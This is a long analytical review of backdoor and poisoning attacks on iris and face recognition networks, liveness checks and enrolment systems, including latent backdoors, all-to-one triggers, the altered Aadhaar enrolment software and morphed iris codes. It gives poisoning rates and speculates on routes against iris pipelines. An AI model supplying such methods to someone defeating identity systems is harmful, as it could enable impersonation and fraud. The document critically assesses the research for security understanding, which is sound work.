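Al-qudah and colleagues call the attack "gray-box", meaning that the attacker can reach either the network or its data but not both. They ran the same code against all three networks, which supports their claim that an attacker need not know the network's design. But the attacker must change the training machine's memory during training, and somebody with that much access could probably alter the labels or the finished weights instead, with a more predictable result. The attack also depends on the program keeping its images in memory. Developers with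 large collections often reread the files in every epoch, which would undo the changes.

If the attack changes only the copy of the dataset in memory, the files on disk stay clean, and an investigator who later examined them would find no sign of sabotage.

### A backdoor that survives retraining

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, came much closer to impersonation. They started from transfer learning, the common practice of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. The developer copies the network, replaces its last layer with one that has an output for each of the developer's own users, and trains on a small local dataset. Training usually changes only the last layer or the last few. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time advised retraining only the last layer.

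Transfer learning normally destroys a conventional backdoor, because the backdoor ties the trigger to one of the network's outputs, such as a certain celebrity, and the developer discards those outputs when retraining the network. The attacker can't tie the trigger to a future user of the new system either, because the original network has no output for that person. In their conference talk *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Yao, Li and colleagues point out that this limits a conventional attack to the short time between retraining and the system's launch.

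Their latent backdoor ties the trigger to the network's internal features instead, meaning the numbers that a layer in the middle or near the end computes from an image. Call the frozen layers f and the retrained layers g. The adapted network identifies an image x by calculating g(f(x)). The attacker prepares f so that, for almost any eye,

f(eye with trigger) ≈ f(target person's eye)

The customer then trains g on clean data to give the target's name when it receives f(target person's eye). For any image with the trigger, g receives nearly the same numbers, so it gives the same name. The backdoor works even though the customer trained g from scratch, and it has no effect until the customer trains the network to identify the target.

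To prepare f, the attacker retrains the original network to reduce a sum of two terms:

ordinary classification error + λ × distance between f(image with trigger) and the target's typical features

The first term keeps the network accurate on normal images, the second pulls triggered images towards the target, and λ sets the balance between them. Yao and colleagues calculated a trigger pattern that already pushed images towards the target's features. They report that random patterns worked less than 20% of the time in a test on traffic signs. Before releasing the model, the attacker restores the original output layer. The published model then has no output for the target, so a customer who checks each output for a backdoor won't find one.

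For the attack to work, the attacker must guess correctly that the target will be one of the people in the customer's system and that the customer will leave the layers that carry the backdoor frozen. The attacker can influence the customer's choice by recommending which layers to freeze, as honest providers also do. The attacker also needs at least one picture of the target, but no access to the customer's images or computers.

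This makes the latent backdoor a supply-chain attack. The attacker controls how the pretrained model is trained, or tampers with the provider's copy, while the customer's own data stays clean. Checking that data for doctored images would therefore miss the attack. Someone who only supplies training images could not carry it out in this form, because it needs the extra term in the training objective. Yao and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks that corrupt training data and use no trigger. The latent backdoor is poisoning only in the wider sense of making a lasting change to a model.

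### The latent backdoor on iris images

Yao and colleagues tested the method on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. For the iris test they began with VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million face images to recognise celebrities. They used a CASIA collection of about 16,000 iris images from 1,000 people. The customer's users were 520 of these people, and the attacker had images of the other 480. The attacker also had three of the target's 16 images, and the customer did not use those three.

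They placed the backdoor in layer 15 and let the customer retrain only layer 16. The trigger was a patterned square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image. To attack the adapted network, they added this square to about 2,900 iris images of people who were not among the 520, and the network identified every one as the target. On clean images, its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.4% for a network adapted from an untouched copy of VGG-Face.

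The attack became less reliable when the attacker had only one picture of the target, but it still worked more often than not:

| Test | Attacker's pictures of the target | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA, 520 people | 3 | 100% | 90.8% |
| CASIA, 520 people | 1 | 78.6% | 91.1% |
| Eight volunteers | 5 | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| Eight volunteers | 1 | 77.1% | 97.7% |

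Images from 32 of the 480 people were enough for the attack to succeed completely. Moving the backdoor one layer earlier, to layer 14, did not change the success rate, but placing it before layer 14 reduced the rate sharply. The backdoor's position matters to the customer because, in a test on faces, retraining from a layer before the backdoor removed it.

The volunteer test was meant to be more realistic. In its scenario, an attacker wants to enter a company building that will soon use iris recognition and knows that a certain employee will be enrolled. The attacker finds five headshots of the employee on Google, crops the irises from them and uses these to prepare the backdoor, along with CASIA images to represent everybody else. The customer's data consisted of 160 images that eight students in the laboratory took of their own irises with their own phones. The target pictures, the attacker's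 other images and the customer's data therefore all came from different sources, unlike in the CASIA test.

The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with pictures from the web, and the use of separate sources is a strength. But the network chose among only eight people, so a random guess would pick the target one time in eight, compared with one in 520 in the CASIA test. The target's features therefore had to stand out much less. The volunteers also used their own phones, so the network may have learned to distinguish the phones or the lighting as well as the eyes, which would make the test easier for reasons unrelated to iris texture. Daugman's software required an iris at least 70 pixels in radius, which few headshots on the web would provide. The backdoor could have relied on coarser features, such as the colour of the eye or the skin around it.

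The success rates also appear to come from very few targets. Yao and colleagues chose one target at random in the CASIA test, and in the runs with a single picture they repeated the attack with each of that person's 16 images. These runs show how much success depends on the picture but not how much it depends on the target, and some people's features may be much harder to imitate than others'.

### How far these tests are from a working iris system

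Both experiments used closed-set classifiers, which identify even a stranger with no trigger as one of the users unless there is a rule for rejecting doubtful answers. The latent backdoor lets the attacker choose which user that is. National registers and border gates need open-set matching, but neither experiment measured false matches against an enrolment record at a chosen threshold. The latent backdoor may also work against open-set systems, because they compare internal features directly, but Yao and colleagues did not test one.

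The groups were also small. A classifier trained on about 700 images of each of 48 people is very different from a register that holds a few images per person for millions of people. The larger CASIA test covered 520 people, and the volunteer test covered eight.

Neither paper describes finding the edges of the iris in its test images and unwrapping the ring before recognition. The classifiers received the eye images as ordinary pictures. This is a serious gap for the latent backdoor, whose trigger was in the corner of the picture, because a system that follows Daugman's sequence discards the corner before feature extraction. A trigger on the iris itself would have to work after unwrapping changed its shape, and the segmentation software might mask it as a reflection. A mark outside the iris could still affect networks that take in the whole eye region, including one of the five that Li and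 colleagues attacked with images recovered from radio signals.

Yao and colleagues call their volunteer test a real-world attack because of where the pictures came from. They describe no physical trigger for irises, and nobody wore one in front of a scanner. An attacker who could only present an eye to the camera would have to turn the calculated square into a lens or a sticker, and the pattern would have to survive being photographed. Inserting images behind the sensor would avoid that problem, but the attacker would then need access to the finished system as well as the pretrained model.

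Another difficulty is that the phone photographs and web headshots were ordinary colour pictures, which show much less texture in dark irises than near-infrared images do. A headshot might therefore give the attacker a poor idea of the features that an iris scanner would capture. CASIA images are closer to real use, and *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes the CASIA-IrisV4 release as near-infrared images taken under controlled conditions. But in the CASIA test, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the customer's data. No test combined near-infrared recognition with target pictures from elsewhere, which is the situation a real attacker would most likely face.

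Finally, neither result carries over to a matcher with fixed Gabor filters, because those filters aren't trained on data. This protection doesn't extend to evasion. To calculate deceptive changes to an image, an attacker usually has to trace errors backwards through a neural network, which conventional iris-code software doesn't allow. In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to imitate the software and calculated the changes on the imitation. The same method wouldn't work for poisoning, because a backdoor planted in the imitation would not transfer to the fixed filters.

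### What has followed

Both experiments are now dated. VGG-Face is an old network, and recognition systems such as ArcIris learn embeddings for open-set comparison instead of ending in a classifier. No later publication seems to have repeated either attack on iris images, at a larger scale or with a complete pipeline. Recent iris security research has mostly studied how finished systems respond to bad images. For example, *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters* (2024) covers physical attacks that fool both the matcher and the liveness check at recognition time. Sneh and Agarwal, in *On the Robustness of Iris Presentation Attack Detectors*, examined how well liveness checks cope with corrupted images. Neither paper covers attacks that alter the training data.

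The practice that Yao and colleagues exploited is still common, though, especially in research on liveness checks. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* tests large pretrained image networks as detectors of patterned contact lenses, paper prints and other fakes, and *SpectraIrisPAD* (2025) also builds its detector on such a network. It is not known whether a latent backdoor would survive in these newer networks, because they differ from VGG-Face in size and design, and a developer may retrain more or fewer of their layers.

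The detectors in *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) learned from iris images alone, so they could not inherit a latent backdoor from a pretrained model. But they had only 960 training images, with another 240 for validation, so an attacker who corrupted ten images would have poisoned about 1% of the training data. The researchers also skipped segmentation and cropped the centre of each picture, which leaves some of the area around the iris in view. A trigger on the eyelid might therefore affect such a detector even if a matcher would discard it, though this is a guess from the design and nobody has tried it.

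Face research offers the closest comparison for liveness checks. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on software that distinguishes a real face from a photograph of one. The attack is meant to let the attacker's fakes through while the detector still blocks everyone else's. The paper describes research on this threat as "notably limited" even for faces.

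Other experiments on faces have tested triggers that a person could wear. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers trained face recognition models to respond to real objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, white tape and an earring, and investigated why earrings failed. The work most closely related to the eye is *SecureGaze* (2025), which concerns software that estimates where a person is looking. The researchers digitally added a white square to the training pictures, and a piece of white tape on a person's face then triggered the backdoor in front of a camera. This suggests that an attacker does not need to photograph the physical trigger in advance. But the software estimated a direction instead of an identity, and it used pictures of the whole face, in which the tape was visible. If an iris matcher isolates the iris before recognition,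 the image it uses would not include tape on the skin.

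## Can one poisoned model compromise a system that compares people it never saw?

In laboratory experiments, researchers have poisoned a single component of a face recognition system so that different people, all absent from the training data, matched the same enrolment record. The attacks worked almost every time in some tests and almost never in others, depending on the trigger and the system's other components. One experiment used the way people handle a phone and the rest used faces, so applying the results to irises is an inference.

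### Why changing labels is not enough

In the simplest backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger in pictures of many people, relabels every picture as one target person, and adds them to the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried this on a face classifier trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of a pair of glasses onto 57 faces and labeled them all as the target. When the same glasses were pasted onto other faces, the classifier identified around 90% of those faces as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as a clean classifier's.

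Fifty-seven images are about one in 10,000 of the collection. But the collection averaged about 470 images per person, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of a typical target's training images.

The attack was less consistent with real glasses. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in sunglasses and then in reading glasses. They found that the training data had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked every time for two of the friends, but for the other three the attack still sometimes failed with 200. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, the attack worked for each friend in at least one of five photographs. In a separate digital test, 57 training images poisoned with a faint, thin-framed pattern gave a success rate of 7.25%.

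In an open-set system, a traveller who enrols after the model is trained has no label in the training data, so an attacker can't use this attack to link a trigger to that traveller. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor got around a similar problem by copying a chosen person's features, but they tested it only on systems that ended in a classifier.

### Reserving a place for the trigger

An all-to-one attack doesn't need to know the victim in advance. It teaches the network to give almost the same embedding to anyone who wears the trigger:

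f(any face with the trigger) ≈ c

The poisoned network maps anyone wearing the trigger to an embedding close to one fixed point. If an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, the system stores such an embedding under the accomplice's name. Anyone who later wears the trigger then matches the accomplice's record.

The attack therefore lets several people share one identity, but it doesn't let them impersonate an unwilling stranger who enrolled normally.

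Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that an attacker can plant this backdoor by altering only the training data, whereas an earlier version also required changing the training procedure. They used five face embedding networks and two poisoning methods. In the poisoned-label method, the attacker adds the trigger to images of random people and relabels them all as one training identity. That identity is only a placeholder, since the developer later discards the labels. In the clean-label method, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of that identity, so the labels stay correct.

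Poisoned labels worked far better. With 5% of the training images poisoned, pictures of different people with the trigger matched each other essentially 100% of the time on all five networks. On one of these, MobileFaceNet, Le Roux and colleagues reduced the share to find out where the attack stopped working:

| Share of training images poisoned | Poisoned images per million | Attack success rate |
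|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.4–4.2% |

The sudden failure probably comes from how rarely poisoned images appear during training. The network adjusts its weights after each batch of 1,024 images. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a poisoned image appears about once every two batches, and at 0.01% only about once every ten. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger in between. If so, the minimum rate would vary with the batch size instead of always being 0.05%.

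With clean labels, a small square in the corner of the image had success rates of only 0.1% to 3.5% on MobileFaceNet, while a large patterned mask over the face reached 100%. This is probably because the network can already recognise the person from an uncovered face without learning the square, whereas a mask that hides much of the face becomes the easiest thing to learn.

The poisoned networks still performed well on ordinary faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the ResNet50 network missed 10.6% of genuine matches when clean and 11.0% when poisoned with changed labels and the small square. MobileFaceNet's miss rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1%. A careful tester might notice that increase, although networks trained separately also differ by chance.

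### A master key, and a pattern that needs no poisoning

A master-face attack would be worse, because it needs no insider. The trigger would move the wearer's embedding close to those of many people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried two versions, one of which let the attacker change the training procedure as well as the data. Neither succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from networks that had trained badly.

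Geometry helps to explain the failure. Suppose the system scales every embedding to length 1 and declares a match when the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is at least δ. If the enrolled embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any one embedding add up to at most 1. One embedding can therefore match at most 1/δ² enrolled embeddings, which is four at a threshold of 0.5. Real embeddings are only roughly at right angles, but if the network separates people well, a master key that matches many of them is unlikely to exist.

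An attacker can also leave every model clean and corrupt only the enrolment record. In an attack called FIBA, which Le Roux and colleagues reproduced, the insider enrols wearing a mask with a calculated pattern. The pattern is so dominant that a clean network gives similar embeddings to everyone who wears the mask. Le Roux and colleagues calculated the pattern on different networks from the ones they attacked, and the mask still worked. The mask is more conspicuous than a small trigger, but the attacker doesn't need access to any training data.

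### Twenty complete face systems

Le Roux and colleagues then built complete systems. In each one, a detector finds the face and marks the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The system uses those landmarks to straighten the face, checks whether it is live, computes an embedding and compares it with the enrolled one. They combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 systems and tested 15 attack scenarios across them, with only one poisoned component at a time.

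Two attacks targeted the detector. A face generation attack trains it to report a face wherever a certain pattern appears, so the later components process the pattern as if it were a face. If the insider and the attacker present the same pattern, the system compares two pictures of that pattern. A landmark shift attack rotates the predicted landmarks by 30 degrees when a face carries the trigger. The system then crops and straightens the face wrongly, and a clean embedding network produces similar embeddings for the distorted faces of different people.

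To attack the liveness check, the researchers added a trigger to pictures of printed or displayed faces and relabelled the pictures as live. They poisoned 10% of the training data for the liveness check, and 5% or 10% for the detector. The liveness checks accepted 99.9% to 100% of fakes with the trigger when tested alone.

For a whole system, Le Roux and colleagues calculated a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of remaining pairs that match

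The next table gives results for the MobileNetV1 detector and the MobileFaceNet embedding network with each of two liveness checks, AENet and MobileNetV2. "Waves" means faint stripes across the whole face or false face. The middle columns are for the system with AENet.

| Poisoned component and trigger | Accepted as live | Then matched | Survival rate, AENet | Survival rate, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
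| Detector, shifted landmarks, waves | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks, solid square | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector, false face, waves | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Liveness check, waves | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Liveness check, glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check, small square | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Liveness check, calculated square | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
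| Embedding network, poisoned labels, small square | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Embedding network, clean labels, small square | 20.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Embedding network, poisoned labels, waves | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| None, calculated mask (FIBA) | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a system. The table supports this for some combinations, but the outcome often depends on the clean components. The landmark shift attack with waves survives 93.4% of the time with one liveness check and 0.9% with the other, although the attacker tampered with neither. A poisoned embedding network matches almost all faces with the small square, but the liveness check first rejects about four in five of them, even though they are real faces with the square added digitally.

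Some triggers fail because the system crops and straightens the picture before the poisoned component receives it. A square calculated to have the strongest effect on the liveness check fooled it every time when the check was tested alone, but only 7% of the time in the complete system. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that alignment damaged the pattern.

### Reading the face results with care

Poisoning accounts for only part of the high match rates for the wave pattern. In the tests with a poisoned liveness check, the clean embedding network still matched different people with waves on their faces 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% when the network itself was poisoned. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but the waves evidently hide much of what distinguishes one face from another. The small square gives better evidence of a backdoor, because similar squares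 produced matches 2.9% of the time with the clean network and 97.8% with the poisoned one.

Even 2.9% is a very high rate of false matches between different people. With another clean network, RobFaceNet, the rate was 11.5%. These rates suggest that the systems used a far looser threshold than a border agency or national register could tolerate. Trigger embeddings might still be close enough together to match at a strict threshold, but the survival rates don't show that they are.

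The survival rate also includes the detection and liveness checks only once, although the insider and the attacker both have to pass them, so it is best read as the attacker's chance of success on one attempt after the insider has enrolled. For the small square and a poisoned embedding network, the chance that both people succeed on their first attempts would be about 4%, though the insider could try again.

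The small square's survival rate rose from 19.8% to 51.3% in the test that added an image-quality filter. A filter can only remove images, so it can't by itself let more faces through, and something else must have differed between the two tests. The figures are therefore a poor guide to whether quality checks help.

Tests in front of a real camera gave mixed results. Printed patterns for the false-face attack worked more than 95% of the time when both people used the same pattern. The landmark shift attack kept switching between normal and false landmarks, and Le Roux and colleagues calculated no survival rate for it. They also trained a backdoor to respond to a beige sticky note, using 20 photographs of the note at different angles. In tests with ten people over two days, this attack worked about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came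 from different days, perhaps because the lighting had changed. It also failed when someone squeezed the note or covered two of its edges with a hand.

### Hiding one fake inside real faces

A trigger can be nearly invisible. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, the attacker chooses one picture of a fake face, such as a photograph of a face on a screen. A neural network then embeds features of that fake in pictures of real faces, leaving their appearance almost unchanged. The attacker replaces some of the live images in the training data with these altered pictures, still labelled "live", so that the trained detector will accept the chosen fake.

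The researchers tested two detectors on two collections of face videos:

| Collection and detector | Poisoned share | Error rate before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.68% → 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.56% → 1.98% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.37% → 8.00% | 43.33% |

They call the attack a realistic threat, but an attacker who can replace at least half of the training data already has extraordinary access. They also write that the STDN detector's error rate hardly changed, but their results show that it rose by half. The experiment does show that data can be poisoned even when the labels are correct and the images look normal. The method is much less convincing as a practical attack than relabelling 10% of the images with an obvious trigger, although someone inspecting the images would find that trigger more easily.

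### Poisoning a network that learns from triplets

The attacks on embedding networks so far used training methods that give each identity a direction. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues instead attacked networks that learn from triplets, as the TripletIris matcher does. Their system recognises phone users from touch and motion data. The attacker adds a trigger to the sample in a triplet that comes from a different person and presents it as the user's own. Training then pulls the impostor's sample towards the user instead of pushing it away.

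In tests on data from 51 users, the attack succeeded 25% to 48% of the time. This is weak evidence for a backdoor, because the poisoned networks also accepted many impostors who had no trigger. For tapping, one network accepted 41% of impostors with the trigger and 40% without it. For browsing a gallery, the same type of network accepted 25% with the trigger and 32% without it. The system was not very accurate to begin with, and the poisoning seems mainly to have made it worse at telling people apart. False acceptances rose in all eight comparisons, although Lahrech and colleagues describe performance on clean data as largely preserved.

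### Iris segmentation

Much like a face detector, a segmentation network locates the region that the rest of the system uses. It receives the whole picture of the eye, so a trigger for it could be on the eyelid or the skin. Unwrapping later discards those parts, but the network would already have responded to the trigger.

By analogy with the landmark shift attack, a poisoned network might misplace the edge of the iris whenever the trigger was present. A learned matcher would then receive an unwrapped rectangle unlike any in its training data, and might give similar embeddings to the distorted irises of different people. The face results make this plausible. They also suggest that a clean liveness check could stop the attack if it examined the same distorted crop, but an iris liveness check may examine the original picture instead and so miss the distortion.

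Fixed Gabor filters aren't trained on irises, so there is no reason for them to confuse all distorted irises. But they might still produce similar codes for different people if the false boundary always placed the edge of the pupil inside the rectangle. The filters would then respond to the same change from dark to bright in every eye, and some of the resulting bits would agree. Nobody has shown that enough bits would agree for a match, and software that checks whether the boundaries are plausible might reject the image.

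An attack similar to the false-face attack may also be possible against iris recognition. A poisoned segmentation network could label a printed pattern as an iris, and two images of the same pattern would produce similar codes, even with fixed filters. The pattern would still have to pass the liveness check, and an operator at an enrolment desk would probably notice the applicant holding it up.

### Iris liveness checks

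The face results seem to transfer most directly to the liveness check. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (Mitcheff, Tinsley and Czajka, 2024) describes effective iris liveness methods, especially those based on modern neural networks, as "data-hungry". The paper deals mostly with patterned contact lenses, which come in many brands. One of its training sets had 4,167 images with such lenses and 4,167 without. At the 10% rate that Le Roux and colleagues used for faces, an attacker would need about 830 poisoned images in a set this size.

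A poisoned liveness check could allow impersonation without an insider. If it accepted a print of the target's iris with the trigger beside it, a clean matcher would correctly match the print to the target, provided the print reproduced enough texture. The more relevant figure here is the share of fakes accepted as live, which ranged from 7.0% for the calculated square to 97.7% for the waves. The survival rates in the face study don't measure this risk, because they count matches between different people.

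Avoiding recognition would be easier still. Mitcheff and colleagues write that a patterned lens "almost certainly leads to a false non-match" when the system compares the covered iris with the same iris uncovered. Someone on a watch-list would therefore need only a liveness check that had learned to accept their particular lens design, not a backdoor in the matcher.

Mitcheff and colleagues also trained liveness checks entirely on artificial images, mainly to protect people's privacy. These checks ranked a random lens image as more suspicious than a random bare eye 90 to 93% of the time, compared with 97% for checks trained on real images. The method would make developers less dependent on collections of eye images, but they would have to trust the model that generated the artificial ones. That model learned from more than 180,000 real images, and an attacker could conceivably poison those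 instead.

### Learned iris matchers

ArcIris learns embeddings with an angular margin, as do two of the five face networks that Le Roux and colleagues attacked, so the same poisoning principle should apply. The 0.05% minimum for faces would be about 143 images in a collection the size of the one used for ArcIris. This comparison is rough because the minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, and because 143 images is more than the collection holds for an average eye.

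Getting the trigger to the matcher is harder than it is with a face, because the trigger must lie on the iris itself and survive masking and unwrapping. One difficulty is that its position in the unwrapped rectangle varies. Imagine a small mark printed on a contact lens, 5 mm from the centre of an iris whose outer edge is 6 mm from the centre. The mark's depth depends on the size of the pupil:

pupil radius 2 mm: (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75

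pupil radius 4 mm: (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.50

The iris texture stays at about the same depth, but the mark doesn't, because it is on the lens. If the lens turns on the eye, the mark also moves sideways. An attacker could include many of these positions in the poisoned images, much as Le Roux and colleagues photographed the sticky note from different angles, but would probably need more of them. The calculated square failed after face alignment, which is a much milder change.

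The small size of the iris is less of an obstacle. The square used to poison the face networks covered about 1.8% of the image. The same share of an iris 12 mm across with a 4 mm pupil would be a square about 1.3 mm wide, or roughly 16 pixels at Daugman's minimum resolution. The software could detect a square that size, but an attentive operator might notice it too.

Near-infrared capture could help or hinder an attacker. Colour is little use in a trigger, because two inks that look different in daylight may look the same in near-infrared light. A pattern obvious to the eye may also disappear, so an attacker would need to test the trigger with a near-infrared camera. But iris scanners usually supply their own light, which might prevent some of the day-to-day variation that seems to have spoiled the sticky-note attack.

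A clean-label attack also looks possible. Someone could contribute correctly labelled pictures of their own eye behind an opaque patterned lens. With faces, this kind of attack worked best when the trigger covered much of the person, and such a lens covers much of the iris. A matcher trained on these pictures might learn to recognise the lens instead of the eye, and would then give similar embeddings to other people wearing the same design. A developer could prevent this by excluding all images with patterned lenses from the matcher's training data.

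### Matchers with fixed filters

All-to-one and master-face backdoors have no counterpart in this kind of matcher, because an attacker can't plant a backdoor in fixed filters. Wearing a pattern at enrolment may have one, because that attack doesn't depend on poisoned training. Gabor filters encode whatever texture is in the iris ring, including the print on a lens, so if an insider enrolled with an opaque lens, somebody else wearing the same design might produce a similar code. The finding that a lens stops people from matching their own bare eye shows only that the lens changes enough bits to prevent a true match. A match between two wearers would require most of their bits to agree, and gaps in the printed pattern, different pupils and a rotated lens would all make that less likely.

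## How can a false enrolment make one person pass as another?

A matcher cannot detect that a template is filed under the wrong name. If an enrolment operator stores Ben's iris under Anna's name, even a perfect matcher will accept Ben as Anna every time and reject the real Anna. A more accurate matcher makes this worse because it rejects Ben less often.

### Four kinds of false record

| False record | What it contains | Who can use it |
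|---|---|---|
| Wrong eye under a real name | Ben's iris with Anna's name and details | Ben passes as Anna |
| Invented identity | A real or fake iris with a name that belongs to nobody | Whoever has the eye or the fake passes as a person who doesn't exist |
| Blended iris | A mixture of two people's irises | Both people pass under one name |
| Over-masked template | A code with almost every bit marked unusable | Many strangers may match by chance |

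To file the wrong eye or invent a person, an attacker needs a dishonest operator or convincing false documents, but does not need to know how the matcher works. To create a blended or over-masked record, the attacker has to control the image or the template. An insider who enrols wearing a trigger also creates a false record, but it helps only people who wear the same trigger.

An invented identity doesn't need a living eye. In *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification*, researchers printed pictures of 54 eyes and showed the prints to an iris camera. In one test they enrolled the prints and later used prints to gain access, and found the system highly vulnerable. The enrolled identity was in effect a sheet of paper that anyone could carry. The attack needs an unattended scanner or a cooperating operator.

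### The altered Aadhaar software

In September 2018, HuffPost India reported that an altered copy of the official Aadhaar enrolment software was in widespread use. Sellers charged as little as 2,500 rupees (about $35) for it.

UIDAI had let private agencies enrol people since 2010 to speed up the programme. Because many places had poor internet connections, the official software ran on the agencies' own computers and uploaded applications later. Operators had to log in with a fingerprint or iris scan, and each computer had a GPS device that was supposed to confirm the computer was at an authorised centre.

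According to HuffPost India, the altered copy let operators log in without the biometric check and disabled the location check, so people could use it anywhere in the world. It also made the check on the operator's iris at login less strict, so a photograph of a registered operator might pass. HuffPost India did not report any change to how UIDAI's central system compares applicants.

Two analysts examined the code for HuffPost India: Gustaf Björksten of Access Now, a digital rights group, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security analyst in Bengaluru. They found that the change to the iris check was marginal but let a high-resolution photograph fool the software. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, reviewed the code and Venkatanarayanan's report, and agreed that the software could let someone get round the security measures and create new entries. In HuffPost India's follow-up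 article, another analyst, Orlando Padilla, counted 26 changes. He found that the software disabled the operator's iris check altogether, which goes further than the original account, and could also override supervisors' approval.

None of them confirmed that a false application made with this software had produced a valid Aadhaar number. HuffPost India said it couldn't test this because uploading fraudulent data is a crime. Biometric Update's *Conflicting accounts of possible Aadhaar breach as UIDAI extends Virtual ID deadline* notes that the original article alleged no specific fraud. Many users may simply have wanted to earn more, since operators earned about 30 rupees per enrolment and the altered software let one operator log in to several machines at once.

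UIDAI called the claim that the software could create false entries "totally baseless". It said it compares all ten fingerprints and both irises of every applicant with those of every existing holder before issuing a number, and that its servers detect and reject applications from tampered software.

HuffPost India disputed the claim about the servers. If an application contains only a note that the operator passed the login check, a forged note could look the same as a real one. HuffPost India inferred from UIDAI's public manuals that applications worked this way, but UIDAI did not say what the applications contained, and the published evidence doesn't settle the question. The argument about comparing biometrics is easier to test, because its limits follow from what a comparison can show.

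### What deduplication can and cannot catch

UIDAI's reply answers one kind of fraud well. Rajendran Narayanan, an academic at Azim Premji University, told HuffPost India that someone able to create entries could collect several people's rations. A person doing this with their own eyes and fingers would have to enrol repeatedly, and each time the search should find their earlier record.

But the search shows only whether the applicant's biometrics are already on file. It can't show whose they are:

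| Enrolment | What the biometric search finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben enrols as himself and later as Anna | Ben's first record | The system flags Ben, unless it makes a false non-match |
| Ben has never enrolled and enrols as Anna | Nothing | The system accepts Ben as Anna |
| The real Anna enrols after Ben has taken her name | Nothing | Two records now carry Anna's name |
| Anna enrols after an operator has filed her eye under Ben's name | The record in Ben's name | Anna looks like a cheat |
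| Someone enrols with a fake iris unlike any on file | Nothing | The system accepts an invented person |

UIDAI also compares names and other personal details before it searches the biometrics, according to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General. That comparison might reveal that there are two Annas, but an official would still have to decide which is real. This could be difficult for older records. The auditor found that UIDAI did not hold identity documents for every Aadhaar number and couldn't say how many were missing.

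Deduplication makes it harder to find someone like Ben. By March 2021 UIDAI had issued numbers equivalent to about 94% of India's projected population, so few adults could still enrol for the first time. An impostor would have to be one of them, come from abroad, or present fake fingerprints as well as fake irises. Deduplication offers no such protection in a new register, because nobody has enrolled yet.

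The search also misses some duplicates. UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, about 0.04% of those issued. Residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers at its Bengaluru office over five years. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India also found cases there in which different residents had received numbers with the same biometric data, which deduplication is meant to prevent. The audit report does not specify whether fraud or careless enrolment was to blame, and the auditors could not obtain the equivalent documents from other regional offices.

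UIDAI told the auditors that deduplication ensures uniqueness with 99.9% accuracy, but this figure is ambiguous. If it means that the search caught 99.9% of duplicate applications, 475,000 misses would imply about 475 million attempts to enrol twice, which is hard to believe when UIDAI had issued only about 1.25 billion numbers. If it means that 99.9% of the issued numbers were unique, there could have been about 1.25 million duplicates, and UIDAI had cancelled fewer than half of them.

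Some records never went through a biometric search. By March 2019 UIDAI had issued about 115 million numbers to children under five, whose irises and fingerprints it does not collect, and about 569,000 to people exempt from giving any biometrics. Children must add their biometrics after they turn five. The system has no earlier iris to compare with, so an operator who captured the wrong child's eye would create the same kind of false record as at a first enrolment.

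The audit mainly covers the years to March 2019, and UIDAI said in 2020 that new contracts had significantly improved its detection of duplicates and fraud. The audit's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the search fails today. But even a perfect search would accept Ben's first enrolment as Anna.

### One record for two people

An attacker may also want a record that matches two people. *On the Feasibility of Creating Morphed Iris-Codes* (Rathgeb and Busch, 2017) describes an attack in which a blacklisted person and an accomplice with a clean record blend their iris data, and the accomplice enrols with the result. Both can then use the same travel document. The idea comes from face recognition, where researchers had already shown that a blended passport photograph could match two people.

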